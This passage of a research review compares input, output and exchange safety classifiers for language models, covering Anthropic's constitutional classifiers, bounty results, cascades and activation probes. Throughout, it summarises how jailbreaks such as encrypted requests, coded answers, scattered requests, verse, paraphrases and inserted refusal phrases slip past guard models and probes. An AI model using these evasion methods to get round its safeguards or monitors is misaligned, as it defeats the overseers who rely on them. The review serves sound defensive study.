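If we assume that the model's replies stay the same, the figures limit how well the output classifier could do on its own. It would still stop the 1.5% of attacks that it stopped in the full system and miss the 0.5% that beat both classifiers, so its attack success rate would be between 0.5% and 12.5%. The input classifier's 2% falls inside that range, so the output classifier could be better or much worse than the input classifier.

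Anthropic designed its input and output classifiers to work together. Coded answers could get past the output classifier, so Anthropic trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code, whatever the coded message contains. Testing the output classifier alone would remove this protection.

In separate experiments on how classifiers improve with size and training data, output classifiers did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. A new jailbreak changes the request but not necessarily the answer, so it may be unfamiliar only to the input classifier. Many of the unfamiliar jailbreaks also damaged the model's replies, which made them look more suspicious. Both reasons support checking outputs for new attacks, though the second would no longer apply if attackers found a jailbreak that left the answer intact.

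A classifier that reads the answer as it appears may also act too late. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 jailbreak attempts by cutting each blocked answer at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 attempts (1.17%), the part the user would have seen was already harmful.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

An operator can save computation by checking only some answers. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested this with Jev, a model that returns a probability for a developer's question, such as whether a text is harmful. They compared three systems on 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous.

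In the first system, the chatbot had no filter. In the second, Jev blocked any request it scored at 0.5 or more. In the third, Jev blocked requests scoring 0.9 or more and let through those below 0.3. For requests in between, the chatbot wrote an answer, and Jev blocked the answer if it scored 0.5 or more. The researchers also worked out what this tiered system would have done without the output review.

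| System | Harmful prompts answered, of 720 | Harmless prompts refused, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| Input filter | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) |
| Tiered filter with output review | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |
| Tiered filter without output review | 47 (6.5%) | 4 (1.6%) |

The tiered filter refuses far fewer harmless prompts than the input filter because its threshold for refusing at input is 0.9 instead of 0.5. Without output review, it would simply be an input filter with that higher threshold, and it would refuse even fewer harmless prompts. The review blocked 13 of the 79 answers it covered, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones.

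Retuning the simple filter supports the same conclusion. With a threshold of 0.765, it refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, like the tiered filter, and answered only 4.6% of harmful ones. When the researchers tuned all three thresholds of the tiered filter together, it answered 3.9% of harmful prompts at the same refusal rate. That small advantage may come from choosing the thresholds on the test prompts. When the researchers set aside 40% of the prompts as a check, tuning produced a tiered filter with no output review, and the two systems performed identically.

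The threshold's effect also depended on the choice of harmful prompts. Of the 720 prompts, 520 came from AdvBench, whose requests are so blunt that Jev gave them an average score of 0.98, and almost any threshold blocks them. The other 200 came from XSTest and scored 0.87 on average, and the chatbot answered many more of them as the threshold rose.

The design puts output review at a disadvantage because Jev received only the answer, not the request. It blocked a reply to a question about choking an opponent in judo. A reviewer given the question as well might have allowed the reply, because the question was about a sport. Cunningham and colleagues found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt when their classifier received both the request and the answer, although the two systems they compared guarded different Claude models.

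The study also counts any reply to a harmful prompt as a failure unless it contains a typical refusal phrase. In a sample of 40 such replies from the unfiltered chatbot, a human reader judged six safe. An output check that correctly releases a safe reply gets no credit under this measure.

The chatbot was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model that refused few of the harmful prompts itself. Its answers were limited to 120 tokens, so the reviewer had little text to judge. Cognetti and Krishnamachari had Jev score all 774 answers that weren't refusals. Those scores are enough to work out how an output check would perform alone, but they don't report answer rates for that arrangement.

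### The same filter at the input and the output

In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire tested an output check alone. They ran Microsoft's commercial content filter on requests only, on answers only and on both, with the same threshold each time. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 answered them, and people judged the answers. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

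| Filter on | Harmful answers shown | Harmless requests blocked | All requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Requests | 16 | 41 | 622 |
| Answers | 30 | 26 | 120 |
| Both | 12 | 65 | 651 |

The first row shows that the models' own training had already prevented most harmful answers. The input filter blocked 581 requests that people had labelled harmful, but without a filter the models gave only 46 harmful answers. A filter would have had far more harmful answers to prevent with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

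The table also shows that how useful a layer looks depends on the order in which the layers are added. The output filter stops 16 harmful answers on an unfiltered system, but only 4 when it is added after the input filter, which has already stopped the other 12. Measuring the layers only in that order would underrate the output filter by a factor of four. Anthropic's output classifier may have been underrated for the same reason.

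The input filter blocked 41 harmless requests and the output filter blocked 26. Using both blocked 65, almost the sum of the two. The filters mostly caught the same harmful answers but blocked different harmless requests, so adding the second filter brought nearly all of its false alarms but only part of its protection.

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection, using GPT-5, a different filter and automatic grading. With no filter, the model gave 75 harmful answers. The input filter reduced that to 16, the output filter to 35, and both together to 11. The output filter again blocked fewer harmless requests than the input filter, 81 compared with 110.

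On these prompts, the input filter was safer but more intrusive than the output filter. It was safer because it blocked half of all requests in the first test, most of them harmful requests that the model would have handled safely. Hu and colleagues count those blocks as a loss, since the user could have had a relevant and safe reply. That makes sense for questions about self-harm, where a careful answer may help, but an operator who would rather not discuss weapons at all could reasonably disagree.

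Both filters were also better suited to short, prompt-like text, which probably helped them at the input. A filter designed for long answers might narrow the gap.

A system can rewrite the answers its output filter flags instead of blocking them. When the researchers had a small model rewrite the flagged answers and checked the results with the same filter, blocked requests in the first test fell from 120 to 3. The number of harmful answers shown stayed at 30 because the filter had never flagged them.

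Output checks don't always raise fewer false alarms. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a test of safeguards for AI agents that act in physical settings, the guard model Llama Guard raised false alarms 18.4% of the time when it checked the agent's plan and 2.7% when it checked at the earlier perception stage. Hu and colleagues also warn that if a chatbot can operate other software, a check on its final answer may come after it has done something harmful.

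Hu and colleagues' prompts were not jailbreaks, which probably explains why their input filter did so well while the input defences in the purple and secret-leak tests failed. Ordinary users mostly say what they want, so their requests are good evidence of what the answers will contain. An attacker can reword a request indefinitely, but the answer is useless to them unless it contains the forbidden material in a form they can recover. This explanation remains an inference, because none of these experiments tested the same trained classifier on both inputs and outputs against attackers who adapted to it. If it is right, an operator who expects determined attackers should rely mainly on the output check, and use the input check to block codes and disguises that would prevent the output check from reading the answer.

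## Tests with fixed attacks and with paraphrases

Microsoft ran one filter on both requests and answers, but tested it only with ordinary prompts. Two other studies ran the same classifiers on both requests and answers against published jailbreaks. Most of these attacks were fixed, meaning researchers had written them to beat the generating model, not the classifier. As in the Purple Problem, a check that handles them well may still fail against an adaptive attack.

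### Published jailbreaks against six filters

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) merged five collections of harmful prompts, removed near-duplicates and kept 417. They paired each one with a harmless prompt on the same topic, so a request for bomb-making instructions has a counterpart about how bomb technology has evolved. They then tested ten published attack methods on five small open-weight models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, though not every method on every model. They used GPT-4 to judge which attempts succeeded.

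OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard check for harmful content. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, and InjecGuard, which builds on it, check for signs of an attack. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is asked whether a text describes harmful behaviour. GradSafe pairs the request with the reply "Sure" and checks the gradients, which show how training on that pair would change a model's weights, for a pattern typical of harmful requests. It therefore works only on requests.

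One attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, leaves the request in plain words and adds a template and a string found by random search. Another, CodeChameleon, encrypts the request and presents it as a programming task. The table shows what share of all attempts and what share of the 417 harmless prompts each filter flagged.

| Filter | Plain request, at input | Plain request, at output | Encrypted request, at input | Encrypted request, at output | Harmless prompts flagged |
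|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 100% | 85% | 10% | 59% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 100% | 96% | 39% | 85% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 100% | 82% | 100% | 51% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 54% | – | 0% | – | 12% |
| o3 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 15% | 100% | 38% | 100% |

The figures for the encrypted attack are from GPT-4o and those for the plain attack are from GPT-4 Turbo, because the published results for the plain attack on GPT-4o repeat several figures from another attack's row. The difference in target doesn't explain the contrast, because on GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's filter caught only 1% of the encrypted attempts at the input and 53% at the output.

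Encryption hid the request from the two filters that look for harmful content, but was much less effective at hiding the answer. InjecGuard caught every encrypted request, probably because it detects the form of an attack. It caught only 46% of harmful prompts with no jailbreak. o3, which can decipher encrypted requests, was the only filter that did well in all four columns without flagging everything. It took about seven seconds and cost about a cent per exchange, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds.

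Prompt Guard flagged every harmful request, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so the result is not useful. This is probably because Xin and colleagues added its "injection" score to its "jailbreak" score. The injection label is mainly useful for finding instructions hidden in third-party documents, and any ordinary request is an instruction. Wang and colleagues found that the same classifier let through 94% of prompts from the TAP attack, whereas in Xin and colleagues' study it flagged TAP prompts at least 94% of the time.

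One main finding is that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak tested. The six filters include Prompt Guard, so the same would be true of almost any set of prompts. The results for o3 support the finding better.

The false-positive rates are also higher than an operator would see in ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts were written to resemble harmful ones. The "harmless" label is debatable for some of them. For example, one asks how to access an ATM remotely, and flagging it isn't an obvious mistake.

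### Counting attacks that had already failed

The output figures in that table are shares of all attempts, including those in which the model refused or gave a harmless answer. A low figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean a filter missed harmful answers. On the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, for example, an attack called DeepInception never succeeded, so the 0% detection rates of OpenAI's filter, Llama Guard and o3 were correct.

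The same problem affects the "pass rate", the share of attempts that neither check flagged. One attack asked GPT-4o for a powerful drink, using "rosemary" as a code name for a banned ingredient. GPT-4o replied with a cocktail recipe containing absinthe and elderflower liqueur. OpenAI's filter flagged neither the request nor the recipe, so the attempt counts as a pass.

Xin and colleagues found higher pass rates on the two Llama models, which resisted most attacks, and concluded that the successful attacks on those models were stealthier. The pass rates don't establish this, because a model that resists attacks produces more harmless answers, which a filter should let through.

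What matters is the share of successful attacks that a filter caught. If a share s of attempts succeeded and the filter flagged a share d of all attempts, it caught at least (d + s − 1)/s of the successful ones and at most d/s, within the limits of 0% and 100%. CodeChameleon succeeded on GPT-4o 71% of the time. Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns, succeeded 43% of the time. The published figures imply these ranges:

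| Successful attacks on GPT-4o | Caught at input | Caught at output |
|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon, OpenAI moderation | 0–14% | 42–83% |
| CodeChameleon, Llama Guard | 14–55% | 79–100% |
| Crescendo, OpenAI moderation | 44–100% | 0–23% |
| Crescendo, Llama Guard | 88–100% | 0–26% |

The ranges don't overlap, so the output check was clearly better against the encrypted request and worse against the gradual one. In Crescendo, the harm may be spread over several answers or depend on what the user asked, and these output filters check only the answer. An exchange classifier might have done better.

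Three attacks on Mistral-7B, another open-weight model, succeeded at least 98% of the time, so their shares of all attempts are nearly the same as their shares of successful attempts.

| Attack on Mistral-7B | OpenAI moderation, input | OpenAI moderation, output | Llama Guard, input | Llama Guard, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request with template | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| TAP | 71% | 34% | 87% | 69% |
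| AutoDAN | 49% | 47% | 67% | 81% |

In TAP, one language model keeps rewriting the request until another model complies. The final prompt is usually a readable scenario in which the aim is still explicit, and the answer may be milder than the request. That could explain why both filters did better on the prompts than on the answers. AutoDAN evolves longer prompts that hide the request in other text, and there Llama Guard did better on the answers.

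In these results, an output check defends against jailbreaks much better than an input check when the attack hides the request. If the request remains readable, an input check can do as well or better, at least until the attacker also tries to get past it.

A few of the published figures are also impossible. The study reports that, for one attack on GPT-4o, Prompt Guard flagged 99% of requests and yet 29% of attempts got past both checks. Small differences in this study aren't worth interpreting.

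### The same guard models on requests and on exchanges

Wang and colleagues sort guardrails by whether they act before the model runs, while it runs, or after it has answered. They tested 13 set-ups against nine attack sets. Three guard models were tested both before and after the model ran, which makes for a cleaner comparison. The versions that ran afterwards read both the request and the answer, so they were exchange classifiers. The table gives the average attack success rate on two target models, one of which, Vicuna, has much weaker refusal training.

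| Guard model | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% |
| Llama Guard, requests | 22.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama Guard, exchanges | 22.5% | 50.3% |
| WildGuard, requests | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| WildGuard, exchanges | 15.8% | 22.5% |
| GuardReasoner, requests | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| GuardReasoner, exchanges | 14.1% | 19.2% |

The choice of guard model mattered far more than where it ran. Replacing Llama Guard with GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before it decides, cut attack success on Vicuna by more than half. Having either guard check exchanges instead of requests changed the attack success rate by less than four percentage points.

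The small advantage for checking requests on Vicuna comes entirely from one attack. LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates human-written jailbreak templates, succeeded 4% of the time when GuardReasoner checked requests and 48% when it checked exchanges. Without that attack, the average success rate against GuardReasoner is 17.0% when it checks requests and 15.6% when it checks exchanges, and WildGuard also does slightly better when it checks exchanges.

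DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, produced the opposite pattern. With GuardReasoner, it succeeded 15% of the time when the guard checked requests and 4% when the guard checked exchanges. With WildGuard, the rates were 33% and 9%. Like the CodeChameleon results, these show that seeing the answer helps most when the attacker has disguised the request.

The position of the check had a clearer effect on harmless users. On 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic, WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% when it checked only the request and fewer than 5% when it checked the whole exchange. The other two guard models also wrongly flagged fewer when they checked the whole exchange. Checking the exchange takes longer because the check has to wait for the answer.

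The effectiveness of guardrails that act while the model runs depended heavily on the model. Gradient Cuff, which measures how a small change to the prompt would affect the model's tendency to refuse, cut attack success on Llama 3 from 23.7% to 14.8%, about as well as WildGuard. On Vicuna, 41.1% of attacks still succeeded, roughly twice WildGuard's figure in either position. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weaker alignment, which gives such a method less to measure.

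They also combine two measures of security, two of computing efficiency and one of false positives into an average score. The resulting ranking is much less useful than the separate results. Prompt Guard comes first because it is small and fast, although it let through an average of about 60% of attack prompts on Llama 3. GuardReasoner, when applied to requests, had the lowest attack success rate but comes last.

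### Translation

On requests, the study's "pass guardrail rate" counts every prompt that the guard model let through, but on exchanges it counts only the harmful answers that the model let through. On one of the nine attack sets, which has 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, Llama Guard's rate was 95.2% on requests and 4.1% on exchanges. The different counts make the second check look more than 20 times better, which is the reverse of the problem in Xin and colleagues' tables.

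Without a guard model, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the Bengali prompts. Llama Guard barely reduced this rate, which stayed at 4.4% when the guard checked requests and fell to 4.1% when it checked exchanges.

On Vicuna, 25.4% of the Bengali prompts succeeded with no guard model. With a guard model in either position, the success rate was about 25% for Llama Guard, 19% for WildGuard and 6% for GuardReasoner, so translation didn't favour one position over the other. The result depended on whether the guard model could handle Bengali, which GuardReasoner mostly could.

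Refusal training may not fully explain Llama 3's low attack success rate. An attack counted as successful only if the answer got the highest of five harm scores, and a small model writing in Bengali may give answers too poor to get that score.

### Reworded answers

An output check should give the same verdict on two answers that mean the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested this on six guard models: two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. A small language model responded to prompts about toxic language and then paraphrased its own responses. Each guard model gave every version a safety score between 0 and 1, and scores below 0.5 counted as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos counted how often at least one paraphrase got a different verdict from the original response.

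This happened in 0.06–0.8% of sets when the original was confidently safe (a score of at least 0.75) and in 36–75% when it was confidently unsafe (a score of 0.25 or less). The second result is alarming because it means that rewording a harmful answer could often get it past the check.

However, this result may rest on very few answers. Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many answers were confidently unsafe. The lowest rate, 35.71%, matches 5 out of 14, and 53.12% matches 17 out of 32, though the true counts could be multiples of these. If the lowest rate does come from 14 answers, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 65%.

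Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. The small model that wrote them judged whether they were equivalent, and in a test on sentence pairs that people had rated, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. Requiring the model to be nearly certain raised this to 92%, but it then accepted fewer than 7% of the pairs that were close in meaning. One published example turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access". Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, which seems reasonable because the two sentences mean different things.

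Even good paraphrases can change a guard model's verdict. One model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, so it would have blocked the second refusal. Unusual styles caused many more errors on safe answers. When the language model rewrote answers in the style of Shakespeare, legal prose, melodrama or pirate talk, the verdict changed in 6–49% of the confidently safe sets.

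Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of an answer a similar score. The rate of changed verdicts for confidently unsafe answers fell from 52% to 8%, averaged over the six models. Most of that drop comes from how they grouped the scores. Training moved some unstable answers out of the "confidently unsafe" group, which lowers the group's rate even if the verdicts on those answers still change.

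Temperature scaling shows the effect. It only stretches or compresses the scores around 0.5, so it can't change any verdict, but it cut the rate for ShieldGemma's ambiguous answers from about 50% to 3%.

It is fairer to count every answer that scored below 0.5. By that measure, consistency training reduced the average rate from 68% to 45%. Among answers that scored above 0.5, the rate rose in five of the six models but stayed below 4%. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark improved slightly in most models. The training is useful, but guard models remain quite sensitive to wording.

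*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that inserting a phrase typical of refusals into a harmful answer can make a guard model label the answer harmless. This is probably because such phrases appear mostly in safe answers in the model's training data.

### Reworded requests

Refusal training is also sensitive to wording, but how much depends on the rewording and the model. Replacing individual words that make a model likely to refuse has a modest effect. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), such substitutions removed 8% to 20% of five Qwen3.5 models' refusals of harmful prompts, with the smallest effect in the largest model. The share of responses that a guard model classified as harmful rose by at most 2.6 percentage points, so most of the lost refusals didn't become harmful answers.

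Verse had a much larger effect. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues used a language model to turn 1,200 harmful prompts into poems, with the same instructions for each. They tested each version once on each of 25 models. The average attack success rate rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse.

| Developer | Prose | Verse |
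|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Some developers had nearly solved the problem, which is the most important result and can't be seen from the average. Qwen3-Max, from Alibaba, looked about as safe as Claude and GPT-5 against attacks in prose, 2.9% of which succeeded, but 55.4% of attacks in verse succeeded. A test in prose alone would have missed that difference. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may no longer hold.

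Bisconti and colleagues tested the hosted models with their providers' default settings. The providers may also have run their own classifiers, so the low rates for OpenAI and Anthropic may not be due to refusal training alone. The graders counted any willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the response contained no usable detail. This could inflate the rates in both columns, so the increase from one to the other is more informative than the rates themselves.

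Smaller models often gave unsafe answers to poems less frequently than larger models from the same developer. GPT-5 nano gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the poems, and the full GPT-5 to 6.1%. The smaller model may have done better because it didn't understand the requests in the poems. If so, its protection came from a lack of ability, as in concept removal, and would weaken as small models improve. None of these rewording studies tested concept removal.

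*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up, reports that harmful requests presented as stories also succeed at high rates across model families with a single prompt.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested whether the activations of 15 open-weight models still register harm when the models fail to refuse. They reworded harmful and harmless requests, framed them persuasively or wrapped them in jailbreak-style text. To compare activation probes fairly with the model's refusals, they set each probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

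At that threshold, the models' refusals caught 32% of harmful prompts, and a probe reading the activations just before the reply began caught 44%. To catch more than the refusals did, the probe must have caught some prompts that the models answered. If it missed a tenth of the prompts they refused, for example, it would have to catch about 22% of the prompts they answered to reach 44%.

The researchers identified refusals by searching replies for typical phrases, which misses sanitised answers and refusals worded differently. Much of the probe's apparent gain came from prompts that had received such replies.

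Each model's probe also tended to follow that model's decision on prompts that one model refused and another answered, so the probe wasn't an independent check. A persuasive framing that makes the model less likely to refuse therefore also lowers the probe's score, and the probe can't catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer.

Probes that read the activations earlier, at the end of the user's request, depended much less on the model's decision. But they caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did, and the better ones only matched a simple classifier trained on the text of the same examples. For a developer with only a modest set of examples, a separate input classifier would give about the same protection as these probes without access to the model's internals. Mishra and colleagues didn't test probes like Anthropic's, which work alongside other classifiers.

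## Bounty programmes and expert attacks on guarded language models

Attackers adapt to defences, so a good test of a classifier is to let skilled people attack it while it runs. Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from such tests. It paid outsiders to attack successive versions of the classifiers that guarded its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also built the classifiers, chose the questions and graded the answers, so results that depend on judgement could be biased.

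### Turning written rules into training data

Training starts from what Anthropic calls a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. In Sharma and colleagues' version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. They consider the permitted list essential for keeping false refusals down.

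Language models then write most of the training data:

1. A model with no training to avoid harm writes requests that cover the categories on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and a filter removes any accidental refusals.
3. Automatic edits translate or paraphrase the examples or wrap them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once.
4. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones, including long attacks and attacks spread over several turns.
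5. The researchers add harmless requests and answers, so that the classifier also learns what ordinary use looks like.

If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new training data, but the data contain only attacks that the developers or their models thought of. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested the classifiers on chemical-weapons jailbreaks that used techniques left out of training. According to Anthropic's later summary, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Some of those jailbreaks were meant to beat classifiers, but the set was fixed in advance.

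### Judging an answer from its opening

The output classifier scores an answer after every token, so it has to predict from the opening whether the whole answer will be harmful. Each training answer has T tokens and a label y, which is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. If pₙ is the probability of harm that the classifier gives after reading n tokens, training minimises

λ × L + Σ BCE(y, pₙ), summed from n = 1 to n = T

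BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log pₙ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₙ) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. L is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, added with weight λ to discourage the classifier from fitting its labels too closely.

The simplest choice for pₙ is the classifier's current score. But in use, the system stops the answer for good as soon as the score crosses the threshold, so Sharma and colleagues also used the highest score so far. If the scores for a harmless answer run 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, the third token adds 0.22 to the loss under the current score but 1.20 under the highest score so far, because the 0.7 still counts. Training with the highest score therefore penalises an early false alarm at every later token.

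Training can become unstable because only the highest-scoring token gets corrected. The researchers therefore start with current scores and gradually shift to the highest score so far, completing the change three-quarters of the way through training.

### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They included academics, experienced testers and newcomers, and they knew how the system was built.

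Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total. For most of the programme, participants could revise a report once after learning which of its answers had passed, which is help a real attacker wouldn't get.

The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the total is usually described as "over 3,000 hours". They calibrated the estimate with participants' own reports of how long they spent, so it may be too high.

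None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine answered more than six at that level. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

The result is good, but how good depends on the threshold for a successful attack. At half detail, nine reports got answers to at least seven of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this mostly to the grading. They also note that none of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unguarded models while leaving the request openly harmful.

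The same classifier could also look much better or worse with different questions. Only four reports answered the hardest question at half detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

One report seemed to contain answers to every question. The researchers traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and they didn't count it as a failure of the classifier. That is fair when measuring how well the classifier recognises harm, but an attacker gets the extra text either way.

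Anthropic's later summary says participants in a bounty on the first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak. The summary doesn't specify which bounty, and the original paper reports no universal jailbreak except the one it attributes to the error. The first generation's record was therefore probably slightly worse than the paper alone suggests.

To estimate how useful partial success is, Sharma and colleagues imagine an attacker who needs help with every step of a long process. They give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one, based on the most successful participant's results. If only detailed answers were useful, the chance of getting ten in a row would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

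This calculation assumes that success on one step is independent of success on the others. But a jailbreak that works on one chemistry question is probably more likely than average to work on the next, and an attacker could look up a missing step elsewhere. The researchers call the model illustrative, and the 0.6% shouldn't be taken as an estimate of real risk.

### Why the output classifier needed to see the request

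In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in using one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless material to get it past the input classifier. They could also evade the output classifier by getting the model to answer in innocent-sounding substitutes.

Some disguised answers, such as text in a common encoding, can be read on their own, but others make sense only to someone who knows the request. Each classifier checked either the request or the answer, and the harmful meaning was clear only when the two were read together. Such answers are a practical version of the coded answers in Glukhov and colleagues' proof.

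Such disguises make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of this general type on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The last score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But the difference between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that harms the answers less.

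The solution was the exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when run on the whole exchange. Many requests split into scattered pieces also became easier to detect once the answer started, because the model tended to reassemble the pieces in ways that looked like a code.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers. It ran on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 throughout, whereas the old output classifier was a smaller model. Any improvement could therefore come partly from using a more capable model to read the answers, not only from showing it the request.

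### Running the expensive classifier only when needed

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a small classifier in front of a larger one, an arrangement called a cascade. The resulting system used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage model accounted for a factor of three, so the other changes, including the cascade, contributed a factor of about 1.8.

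OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, but its first stage screens for topic, while Anthropic's screens for jailbreak attempts. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier flags conversations about biology, for example, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines them.

A cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage misses. If the small classifier flags 95% of attacks and the large one catches 99% of those, the system catches about 94%, and a better large classifier could raise that to at most 95%. Filters that are much faster than the model have proven limits, so a first stage that uses very little compute is an obvious place to attack. Anthropic set its first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal tests.

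The small first-stage classifier still had to process everything and used about 77% of the cascade's compute, so further savings had to come from that stage.

### Reading the model's activations

An activation probe takes very little computation because the generating model has already computed the activations. At each token t, the probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds the results to get a score zₜ. A positive score means that harm is more likely than not. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

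They made two changes to the usual way of training a probe. First, they average the scores over the last 16 tokens to get a smoothed score z̄ₜ, so that a single odd token can't trigger a block. (In use, a running average does the same job with less memory.) Then they weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe thinks the exchange looks at that point:

Σ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

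The function σ turns the smoothed score into a probability. The weights are a softmax, with a denominator that sums over all token positions s in the exchange, so they add up to 1. A small τ concentrates the weight on the most suspicious tokens, and a large τ spreads it more evenly. The researchers used τ = 1.

The weighting solves a problem that arises when one label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give forbidden instructions. An unweighted loss trains the probe towards a score of 1 on that paragraph in one case and 0 in the other, so the probe learns to give it 0.5, which is far too high for harmless text.

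With the softmax, if the smoothed score is −4 during the opening and 3 during the instructions, a token in the opening gets about a thousandth of the weight of a token in the instructions. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. If the score jumps to 3 in an answer that is harmless throughout, the same weighting makes the penalty for that mistake very large.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work they had never used in training. They set all the thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small classifier from the cascade's first stage and nearly as few as the larger one from its second. The smoothing, the weighting and reading every layer of the model instead of a few all helped. However, the probe flagged harmless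 scientific requests more often.

### Why a probe and a classifier do better together

Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's score caught more attacks than using either alone, and worked better than averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers. The two separate classifiers probably make similar mistakes because both are language models that read the same text, so a misleading phrase may fool both. The probe uses the generating model's internal activations, and its scores were less closely correlated with the larger classifier's.

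Averaging two classifiers' scores helps less when their errors are more correlated. Suppose, for example, that two equally good classifiers give a certain kind of attack a mean score two standard deviations above the threshold, with normally distributed errors. Each alone misses about 2.3% of these attacks. Averaging their scores multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The pair then misses 2.0% of the attacks if ρ is 0.9 and 1.0% if ρ is 0.5.

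The probe helps because it is nearly as accurate as the classifier it joins and only weakly correlated with it. Low correlation alone wouldn't be enough, since random numbers are uncorrelated with the classifier too. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same attacks they used to measure it, which normally inflates the result. Here it probably made little difference, because equal weights did almost as well.

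The production system uses the probe in both ways. The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

Anthropic also argues that a probe is harder to fool, because an attacker can influence a model's output more easily than its internal representations. That may be true of these probes, but the comparison above is not good evidence for it because it used fixed attacks. Persuasive wording fooled the simpler probes that Mishra and colleagues tested.

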